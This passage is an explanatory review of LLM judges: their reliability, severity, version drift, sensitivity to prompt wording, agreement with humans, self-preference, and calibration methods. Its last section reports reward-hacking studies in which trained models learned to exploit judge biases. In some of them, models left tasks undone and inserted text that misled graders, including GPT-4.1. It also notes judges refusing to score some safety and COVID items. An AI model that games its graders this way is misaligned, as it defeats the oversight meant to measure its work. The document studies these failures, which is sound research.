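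*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, can reveal little about the judge. Zhu built short science answers from known statements, so the correct verdict on every item of a ten-item checklist was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. Its KR-20 was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 that a judge with no errors would have had.

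The coefficient depends heavily on the sample. If all the responses are about equally good, there is little difference in overall quality to make the criterion scores rise and fall together, so their correlations are low. In Zhu's simulations, a judge whose error rate stayed at 4.7% had a KR-20 of 0.01 on responses of similar quality and 0.68 on responses that varied widely. A judge that made twice as many errors as another could match its coefficient by scoring a more varied sample.

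Shared errors can raise the coefficient too. If an answer's style leads a judge to wrongly pass it on several criteria, those verdicts become correlated, which looks like consistency. Independent errors at Haiku's rates would have reduced KR-20 to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered within responses and questions, which brought it back up to 0.52.

A coefficient based on repeated runs has the same dependence on the sample. For the study of student essays, Sunkavalli calculated

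dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + run variance / number of runs)

Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. With the averages for all the judges, one run gives 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88. If the essays' scores had been half as spread out, their variance would have been a quarter as large, and the same noise would have given 0.65.

Error rates are more useful to a developer, although they require correct answers for at least a sample. In Zhu's data, Haiku marked 10.4% of the items missing from an answer as present, and 0.1% of the items present as missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite first.

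### Harsh and lenient judges

*Severity* is a judge's tendency to score lower than a reference, such as human raters. Correlation doesn't measure it, because subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

Sunkavalli's judges scored the Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B's scores were 30 points higher than the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 189 points lower. Yet their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would slightly prefer Sonnet 4.6 and might not notice that it fails far more students.

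The typical error, measured as the root mean square (which gives large errors more weight), combines severity with the disagreement that remains after correcting for it:

error² = severity² + remaining disagreement²

Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of the 12 judges, had an error of 243 points against the human scores, compared with 183 for Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the effect of severity lowers these errors to about 153 and 181. Adding 189 points to each of Sonnet 4.6's marks would therefore make it the closest of the 12 to the human scores.

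The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, with no information about who marked them. This makes the zero point for severity uncertain but doesn't affect the differences between judges. On the English essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread further than two people, but after allowing for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Similarly, in Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64.

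Averaging repeated calls doesn't correct severity. Sunkavalli divided the variance in the Portuguese scores by source:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the judges | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

More calls reduce only the variance in the last row. Even an unlimited number would leave about four fifths of the variance that comes from judging. Setting the temperature to zero left less run-to-run variation for extra calls to remove and hardly changed severity.

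### Calibrating on essays that people have scored

The simplest correction is to have people score some essays, calculate how much lower or higher the judge's scores are on average, and adjust all its later scores by that amount. Sunkavalli tested this on essays that had played no part in the adjustment:

| Human-scored essays used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
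| 100 | 160 |

Most of the improvement came from the first ten essays. Stretching or compressing the judge's scale as well reduced the error to 154 with 100 essays, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The error stays large because an average adjustment can't correct the judge's mistakes on individual essays.

With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passes. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified 26%. Some of those may be mistakes in the human scores. Even so, Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unaided.

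A single adjustment also works badly if severity depends on essay quality. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include many that the human marker happened to overrate. To check, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with a second person's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

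An adjustment may not carry over to another rubric either. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score instead of five criterion scores, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Anyone who replaces a formula with the judge's own overall score should calibrate again.

### When the judge model changes

A new version of a judge can change its severity without warning. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Portuguese essays:

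| Old and new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, scores fell by 133 points while the correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.53. Quadratic weighted kappa, which is partly sensitive to severity, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. A school that made this switch would see its students' average drop by about three quarters of a standard deviation even if their writing hadn't changed.

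Keeping the old version avoids this only while the provider offers it, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so changes in its software may also have contributed to the shifts.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on four data sets and found no significant improvement in any of nine tests. But replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on the test with misleading answers from 46% to 62%.

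A developer can detect a change by scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions and comparing the results. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It would usually miss the 19-point shift between the Opus versions, because the difference between the two versions' scores varies from essay to essay. Even if the standard deviation of these differences is only 47 points, the lowest value in the study, their average over 20 essays has a standard error of 47 / √20 ≈ 10.5 points, and a shift of 19 is less than twice that. With 100 essays, the standard error drops to 4.7 points and the shift becomes easy to detect.

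If people have also scored the fixed essays, the developer can use those scores to recalibrate the new version. Recalibrating with 100 essays removed the artificial 133-point drop almost exactly on average, and a single calibration was usually off by no more than 13 points. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system it grades. If a chatbot's scores fall but the fixed items' scores stay the same, the judge probably hasn't changed, and the drop comes from a change in the chatbot's answers or in the questions it receives.

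Calibration can't correct every change between model versions. When *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that selected the best 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed. The new judge gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. Adding points to every score can correct a shift in severity, but it can't restore distinctions that the judge no longer makes. It also can't undo a change in how the judge weighs the criteria, for example if the new version gives less weight to safety and now ranks answer A above answer B. The paper recommends using about 200 calls before deployment to check which kind of change has occurred.

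### Rewording the instructions

A developer can change a judge's scores without changing the model at all. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same 880 items with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges gave only a verdict or score. As in the test of reversed scales, the measure allows for judges' disagreement with themselves. It is the agreement between wordings minus the agreement between identical prompts:

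| Task | Effect of rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary, 1–5 | −18.1 |
| Whether a statement is correct, yes/no | −5.7 |
| Which response is better | −4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant | −3.4 |

The effect was by far the largest for coherence, the only graded scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence scores into high (4 or 5) and low, the effect shrank to 7.4 points. Much of the instability therefore consisted of moves between neighbouring scores. No independent raters checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing, so small differences in meaning could account for some of the effect.

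A judge with poor repeatability can look less sensitive to wording than it is. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence score every time when the prompt was identical but only 66.8% of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 33 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only 5 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, because its scores already varied often when the prompt was identical.

Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. When the judge was asked for only a label, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in an unchanged rerun, and the total fell by about 4 points. Telling the judge to put accuracy first raised that share by 6.7 percentage points over a rerun but hardly affected the total, so a developer who watched only the total would have missed the change. Rewording can also alter severity. After Sunkavalli paraphrased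 the rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. It makes sense to settle the wording before calibrating.

### Refusals and lost scores

When a judge explains before scoring, the score is lost if the explanation reaches the length limit. In an early test, Ayyagari lost about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts because the output reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Explanations for this task normally take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari thinks the model got stuck repeating itself, probably because the test allowed it very little hidden reasoning. Requiring separate fields for the explanation and the verdict, with the explanation still first, almost eliminated the problem.

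Some scores arrive in a form that software can't use. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports judges that wrote "high" instead of a number, gave a range such as "7–8" or chose a number outside the scale. Together, these failures and explanations that ran too long affected less than 3% of each judge's output.

Refusals are harder to spot because they tend to concentrate on particular questions. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a small Brazilian model, Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. The software averaged the other four without reporting that two were missing. In the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet refused 25% of the requests to compare passages about COVID-19 and gave unusable output for another 22%. Only one other judge refused any of them. Zhu couldn't read Haiku's output for 30 of 210 answers, and all 30 were answers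 to three of the 15 questions.

The software's default response to a failure can distort the results further. If answers average 4 and a program records a lost score as 0 for 5% of them, the average drops to 3.8. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) recorded failed network requests as 0 in its original runs. Yang and colleagues had two judges debate their verdicts, and the software recorded a vote for answer A when it couldn't read a first-round verdict. They didn't record how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in accuracy after a debate came from the debate itself.

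*DramaGrow* (2026) counts every missing verdict as an error. That is reasonable when testing a judge, because a judge that returns no verdict has failed. A developer comparing models can report how many scores went into each average and use only the questions on which the judge scored every model.

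## Where the scores differ from human ratings

Calibration can make a judge's average score match the average from human raters, but the judge and the raters may still disagree about individual answers. The judge causes only part of that disagreement, because human raters also disagree with one another.

### How closely people agree with one another

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had GPT-5 grade work that people had produced with a chatbot's help. The tasks were to reproduce a target image, write to an employer about a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored each piece from 1 to 5 on four criteria, without explanations. Three people from the researchers' lab then scored 54 pieces per task with the same rubric. The first two columns show the Spearman correlations from the paper:

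| Task | Between two people | Between the judge and the average of three people | Expected for a fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude from the averages that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the comparison favours the judge. Averaging three people's scores cancels out some of their individual quirks, so almost any sensible rater will match the average better than it matches one person. If two people's scores have a correlation of r, a further person like them should have this correlation with the average of k people:

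r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.298 and k = 3, the result is 0.41, well above the judge's 0.301. By this standard, the judge did better than another person on the images and worse on both writing tasks. The samples are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval around the judge's 0.171 for the messages runs from about −0.10 to 0.42, which includes the 0.39 expected of a person. Unlike the human raters, the judge also had the job advertisement when it scored the messages.

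Morabito and colleagues call human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge on such subjective rubrics. The judge's result on the images shows that the ceiling is higher than the correlation between two people. A judge that always gave the average score of a very large group of similar raters would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the average of three raters. A judge that only matches a low level of human agreement could therefore still improve a lot. Equal correlations also don't mean that the judge and the people respond to the same things. Two people might both score an acronym highly because they find it funny, while the judge scores it highly because the phrase makes sense.

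Physicians also disagree with one another about medical answers. Han and Kim compared judges with physicians on 799 yes/no decisions from HealthBench, leaving out those on which the physicians had tied. They excluded about 18% of the decisions, nearly all of them apparently ties. Any verdict on a tied decision contradicts half of the physicians. With ties included, even a perfect judge could therefore match an individual physician's verdict at most 91% of the time, and less if the physicians also disagreed on some of the other decisions.

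### Agreement by type of criterion

Judges agree with people most when a criterion asks for something definite and checkable. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the rubrics list the steps and likely mistakes in a mathematical solution, for example "Expands the product correctly", followed by the formula that should result. GPT-OSS-20B judged 664 such items and agreed with labels from two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. Outside experts might agree with the judge less often than people who helped design the method.

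Overall preferences are harder for LLM judges to match. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts compared two plans for each of 100 machine learning research projects. The best of three judges, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the experts' majority on 75.3% of the projects, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.27. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 50%, with a kappa of 0.08.

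Replacing overall preferences with concrete items may not bring judges closer to experts. The same judges did even worse on this study's rubric items, agreeing with the experts on only 39% to 59% of them, with kappas of 0.10 to 0.25. Items such as whether a proposed system is fully automated look concrete, but the judges were stricter about partial fulfilment and accepted only 22% to 49% of the items that the experts had accepted. The paper's automated grading fails an item if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive, whereas the experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all.

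Judges can also be more lenient than people. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had 12 people, mostly computer science students, and three LLM judges assess 24 explanations of software bugs. These are the averages for the three judges, with kappa calculated from the other columns:

| Criterion | People pass | Judges pass | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
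| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 0.09 |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 0.00 |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 0.06 |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 0.03 |

The LLM judges were far more lenient about brevity than the human raters. The 12 raters found brevity the hardest criterion to apply, and they did not agree unanimously on it for any of the 24 explanations.

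The kappas don't support Porbeck and colleagues' view that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the other three criteria. One judge, Grok-4.1-fast, gave every explanation a pass for its next steps, so its agreement of 90.3% is just the rate at which people passed them. The paper's figures also imply that at least half of the people passed every explanation on each of these three criteria. With so few bad explanations in the sample, the study can't show whether the judges would have recognized one.

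A judge can also be more useful for comparing models than for scoring single responses. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, the judge's scores broadly followed human ratings when averaged by model, but often differed on individual interpretations. The judge's coherence scores followed the human ratings most closely. Coherence was also the only quality named in both the judge's rubric and the human rubric, so the mismatches on other criteria may partly come from differences between the rubrics.

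### Length, style, self-preference and missing knowledge

If a judge gives its own responses higher scores than another model's, they may simply be better. To separate quality from favouritism, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 requests and then score all 5,364 answers on up to six criteria. Three trained people rated every answer too. The researchers then fitted a regression:

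judge's score = judge's severity + β × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for own family + criterion effect + error

If the judge scores its own answers higher on average than other answers that people rate equally, the regression attributes the difference to the bonus for the judge's own answers. The bonus for the judge's own family covers answers from other models by the same developer.

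GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than human ratings would predict, and the GPT and Claude judges did the same for other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral judges didn't favour models in their families, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than human ratings would predict. The effects were small, but so were the differences between good models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and each raised its own score by roughly that much.

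Human scores are an imperfect measure of quality, which could exaggerate the bonus. If GPT-4o's answers are better in ways that the raters missed, a judge that scores them accurately will look biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the human scores with the average scores of judges from other model families, and the results stayed much the same. All nine models they tested are now old. More recently, Morabito and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points above the human average and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points above it. The 0.18-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

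In *Play Favorites*, judges gave longer answers higher scores, but length had almost no effect once the regression controlled for human scores. People also rated the longer answers higher, and the regression can't show whether this is because those answers were better or because people and judges share a bias toward length.

Length can still cause problems. In the experiments by Tapwal and colleagues, small judges shifted towards the summary padded with redundant text. A long response also has more chances to meet the items on a checklist, so it can get a higher total even if every verdict is fair. In the ibuprofen rubric, for example, an answer that lists ten warning signs is more likely to include the one the criterion names.

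Style can also sway a judge, as Tapwal and colleagues found when they rewrote summaries in a more confident tone. It may explain some self-preference. Earlier research that Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite found that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own phrasing, or that of related models, is likely to be predictable to it. If this is the cause, removing model names from the prompt won't help.

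The evidence about missing expert knowledge is less direct. When three frontier models graded research plans, they agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered a rubric item (kappas of 0.57 to 0.63) but much less on whether it had an overlooked flaw (0.20 to 0.34). A judge can check coverage by reading the plan, but it has to know the field to find a flaw that the rubric doesn't mention. Opinions about what counts as a serious flaw also differ, so lack of knowledge is only one possible reason for the lower agreement.

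### One rubric, two defensible readings

Sometimes a rubric leaves open a question on which qualified people disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in the Thai bar examination. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 essays from 0 to 10. All of them received the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

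Examiners and judges largely agreed on ten of the essays. Most of the disagreement was over the other five, which all answered one question about when a company is bound by its director's actions. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the case. The rules give a correct answer 7 or 8 points if the reasoning is good and at most 1 if it is unusable, but they don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

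Nearly all the judges' marks agreed with the majority's. On the three clearest cases, 22 of the 26 judges gave average marks between 5 and 8, and three averaged between 3 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the stricter examiner with an average of 2.3, but its marks weren't consistently in that range. Model size, price and developer made no apparent difference.

On the ten undisputed essays, three leading judges and the examiners both had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. Across all 15 essays, alpha was 0.77 for the judges and 0.36 for the examiners, because the judges agreed on one reading of the other five essays while the examiners disagreed. A developer who looked only at the overall figures could easily misread them as showing that the judges were twice as reliable.

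Choosing the judge that agrees best with the examiners would reinforce the problem, because it would reject a judge that shared the minority's reading. Averaging the examiners' marks doesn't solve it either, since 7, 7 and 1.5 average 5.2, a mark none of the three would have given. The sample is tiny, and one examiner's view may not represent many others. But this examiner agreed with the colleagues on the other questions, so the low marks don't come from general harshness. Someone with authority over the exam would have to decide how many marks to deduct for the missing section and write that into the rules.

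The study also shows how much a model answer can help. When eight of the judges were given the exam questions to answer, they averaged 13.1 points out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15. Given the model answer, they still marked the undisputed essays much as the examiners did.

### Clearer rubrics and closer agreement among judges

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. A developer could find such criteria by comparing the judges' scores, without paying anyone to label responses, then have a model rewrite them. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used news summaries from SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench, and chat replies from USR.

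They first split the rubrics into 75 clauses, and had the judges apply every clause to a fifth of the responses. In each rubric, they then selected the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to five and never more than half. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote these 23 clauses after seeing the disputed responses and the judges' reasons. It never saw a human rating. As a control, it also rewrote 23 other clauses in the same way. The judges then scored the remaining responses without explanations. The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses:

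| Data set | Agreement among judges, compared with the original | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's *τ* for SummEval, Spearman's *ρ* for USR, and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" verdicts.

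On SummEval, the judges' agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.65, and both gains on that data set met the criteria Han and Kim had fixed in advance. Choosing the disputed clauses mattered, because rewriting other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' scores came no closer to the human experts' ratings. None of the changes on the other two data sets met the criteria.

The likely reason is that disagreement among judges shows where a clause is ambiguous but not what people understood it to mean. Suppose some judges accept "if in doubt, ask your doctor" as advice to see a professional and others don't. An editor could make them all agree by writing that any mention of a doctor counts. But if the pharmacists who rated the answers had expected a clear instruction to ask first, the judges who had been right would now be wrong too.

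On all three data sets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the rewriting of disputed clauses than after the control rewriting. The gaps were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and each could be chance. A small benefit is also possible, since the 95% interval for SummEval runs from −0.037 to 0.021. The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, so the editor's wording might mainly suit that family. That seems unlikely to explain the SummEval result, because agreement rose at least as much among three small judges from different companies.

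HealthBench was a weaker test. The rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of its test decisions, and none of them came with graded examples.

An explanation can help show why a score is wrong. One HealthBench criterion counts as met only if the response asks no follow-up questions. In a check before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions. It correctly explained that the reply should fail, but then mixed up the two verdicts and marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, so it is unclear whether it made the same mistake.

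Asking for explanations didn't improve overall agreement with physicians. HealthBench's official grading prompt, which puts an explanation before the verdict, had a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the original rubric with verdicts only. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause of the lower score.

Han and Kim recommend finding unclear clauses by checking where judges disagree, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

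### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A sample of human labels can also correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad responses on one criterion, and the judge passes 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. In a new batch, the judge passes 60%. If it makes errors at the same rates as before, then

observed pass rate = 0.9 × true pass rate + 0.3 × (1 − true pass rate)

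Let *a* be the share of good responses that the judge passes and *b* the share of bad ones. Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

The judge overstated the pass rate by 10 percentage points. It also understates differences between models. If two models' true pass rates differ by 10 points, their observed rates will differ by only 6.

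The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because *a* and *b* are themselves estimates. If *q* is the observed rate, *p* the corrected rate, *N* the number of responses in the new batch, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ the numbers of good and bad responses in the labelled sample, then

variance of *p* ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + *p*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*₀] / (*a* − *b*)²

With 1,000 responses in the new batch, the standard error is 5.2 points, so the 95% interval is about 40% to 60%. Scoring a million more responses with the judge would narrow the margin only from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

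The formula also divides by *a* − *b*, so it is useless for a judge that passes good and bad responses at nearly the same rate. Porbeck and colleagues' figures for brevity imply that the judges passed about 91% of the explanations that a person had passed and 89% of those that a person had failed. A one-point change in the observed rate would then move the corrected rate by about 40 points. Judges do much better on some criteria than on others, so a developer needs separate values of *a* and *b* for each criterion.

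If people can label responses from the new batch itself, other methods are better than the formula. Human labels on a random sample of 200 would give the pass rate to within about 7 percentage points without any judge. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend, combines such a sample with the judge's scores. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the sample to the judge's pass rate for the whole batch. With the best weighting of the judge's scores, the margin in this example falls to about 6 points. Spiliopoulou and colleagues advise estimating the difference separately for each criterion, and separately for models from the judge's own family and models from other families.

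The formula with *a* and *b* is therefore most useful when a developer wants to reuse old labels on new batches. It still works if the new batch contains more good responses than the old one, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But the rates may change. For example, a new model might make subtler mistakes, so that the judge passes 50% of its bad responses instead of 30%. If half of the model's responses are good, the judge will pass 70% overall, and the formula will give an estimate of 67% good responses instead of the true 50%. Updating the judge or testing a model from its own family can also change the rates.

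A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% suggests that the judge's error rates may have changed, but most changes won't push the corrected rate outside that range. A developer can detect such changes by periodically having people label a fresh random sample. With 100 bad responses in each sample, a rise in *b* from 30% to 50% would be almost three times its standard error. A sample of only the responses that the judge failed or scored with low confidence would be misleading, because the judge's error rates on those are likely to differ from its rates on the whole batch.

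## What happens when a model is trained on the scores

A judge's error rates are especially likely to change when a developer trains a model on its scores, because training changes the responses the judge grades.

### From criterion scores to a reward

At each training step, the model writes several responses to the same question, the judge scores each one, and a formula combines its criterion scores into a reward. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, then compares the rewards within the group by calculating each response's *advantage*:

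advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes answers A and B on ibuprofen and two others, and the reward is the weighted sum from before:

| Response | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4.1 | +0.5 | +1.23 |
| Answer B | 3.8 | +0.2 | +0.49 |
| Third answer | 3.5 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Fourth answer | 3.0 | −0.6 | −1.48 |

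Training makes responses like A and B more likely and responses like the other two less likely. It reinforces A most strongly, although A gives the maximum dose without advising the person to ask a professional. The judge's explanation of the low safety score has no effect, because the algorithm receives only the reward.

If all four answers had a reward of 3.8, every difference from the average would be 0, which is why the model learns nothing from a group of identical rewards. Partial ties also lose information. Zhang and colleagues, who compared true/false verdicts with ratings as training rewards, give the example of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied. The six best responses all have an advantage of about 0.47, so the model learns to avoid the other two but can't learn which of the six is best.

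Near-ties cause the opposite problem. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A tiny difference, which may be only noise in the judge's scores, then has as much influence as a large one. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, leave out the division for this reason. They also scored each group of 16 responses ten times. A response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time, so training would sometimes encourage and sometimes discourage the same response. Adding code that checked requirements such as length reduced this rate to 11.8%.

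### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge score it far too high. A test on 500 ordinary responses would probably include none of these, and the judge could look excellent. A training run that samples 100,000 responses would include about 100. Each would tend to get an above-average reward, so the feature would become more common and the judge would misgrade a growing share of responses.

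Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = quality + bias + noise

Training can amplify a judge's bias because the bias favours the same feature every time, whereas much of the random noise in scores averages out over a long run. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B eight times, each time adding 0.5 to the reward for responses with one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six runs, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

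The damage varied with the bonus. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise reduced the score to 36.1, but the models trained with two other bonuses scored slightly above the untrained one. The bonus was large, so the effects of a judge's natural biases may take longer to appear.

Some selection for high scores is useful. When Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the best of four responses from an untrained model, a separate grader scored the chosen response an average of 7.8 points higher than a single response. With forty responses to choose from, the average gain was 17.2 points. Training selects for high scores much more strongly, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already pushed towards high scores.

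### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, is the most detailed comparison of judges used to train other models. The researchers treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, then used those judges to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

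Judges without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict gpt-oss-120b's score from 0 to 9 directly. Reasoning judges, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate its hidden reasoning as well and then had further training with a reward for accurate scores. The researchers also tested judges that learned to reason from that reward alone, and a judge without reasoning that received a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed set of responses:

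| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | fell to a low level |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | fell to a low level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reward alone | 0.860 | ended low |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 0.859 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 0.893 | kept rising |

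The judge with rubrics agreed most closely with gpt-oss-120b, but gpt-oss-120b still gave low scores to the models trained on that judge's scores. The 4B judge had the lowest agreement in the table, and models trained on its scores did well. In every row, the judge used in training ended up giving very high scores to the models it had trained. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

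The two results that looked successful were also failures. The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the model left the task undone and included text that misled the judge about what a good response would be. Gpt-oss-120b gave such outputs high scores, even after the researchers added rules against this strategy to its prompt.

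The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing requests, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on difficult requests. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar methods and scored 90.8% on the creative writing requests and 86.2% on the difficult ones, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach this level on Arena-Hard.

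Models trained with the reasoning judges may have got high scores from gpt-oss-120b because those judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. A judge that reasons like gpt-oss-120b probably makes similar mistakes, so an output that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Judges that learned to reason without imitation agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well on ordinary responses, but models that exploited them didn't get high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

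None of these judges explained a score for each criterion before giving an overall score. Even the judge with rubrics gave only a single score per response, with no visible explanation. The judges are also old by current standards. A newer one might detect this strategy, but the model being trained could then learn another.

### Better training without more accurate scores

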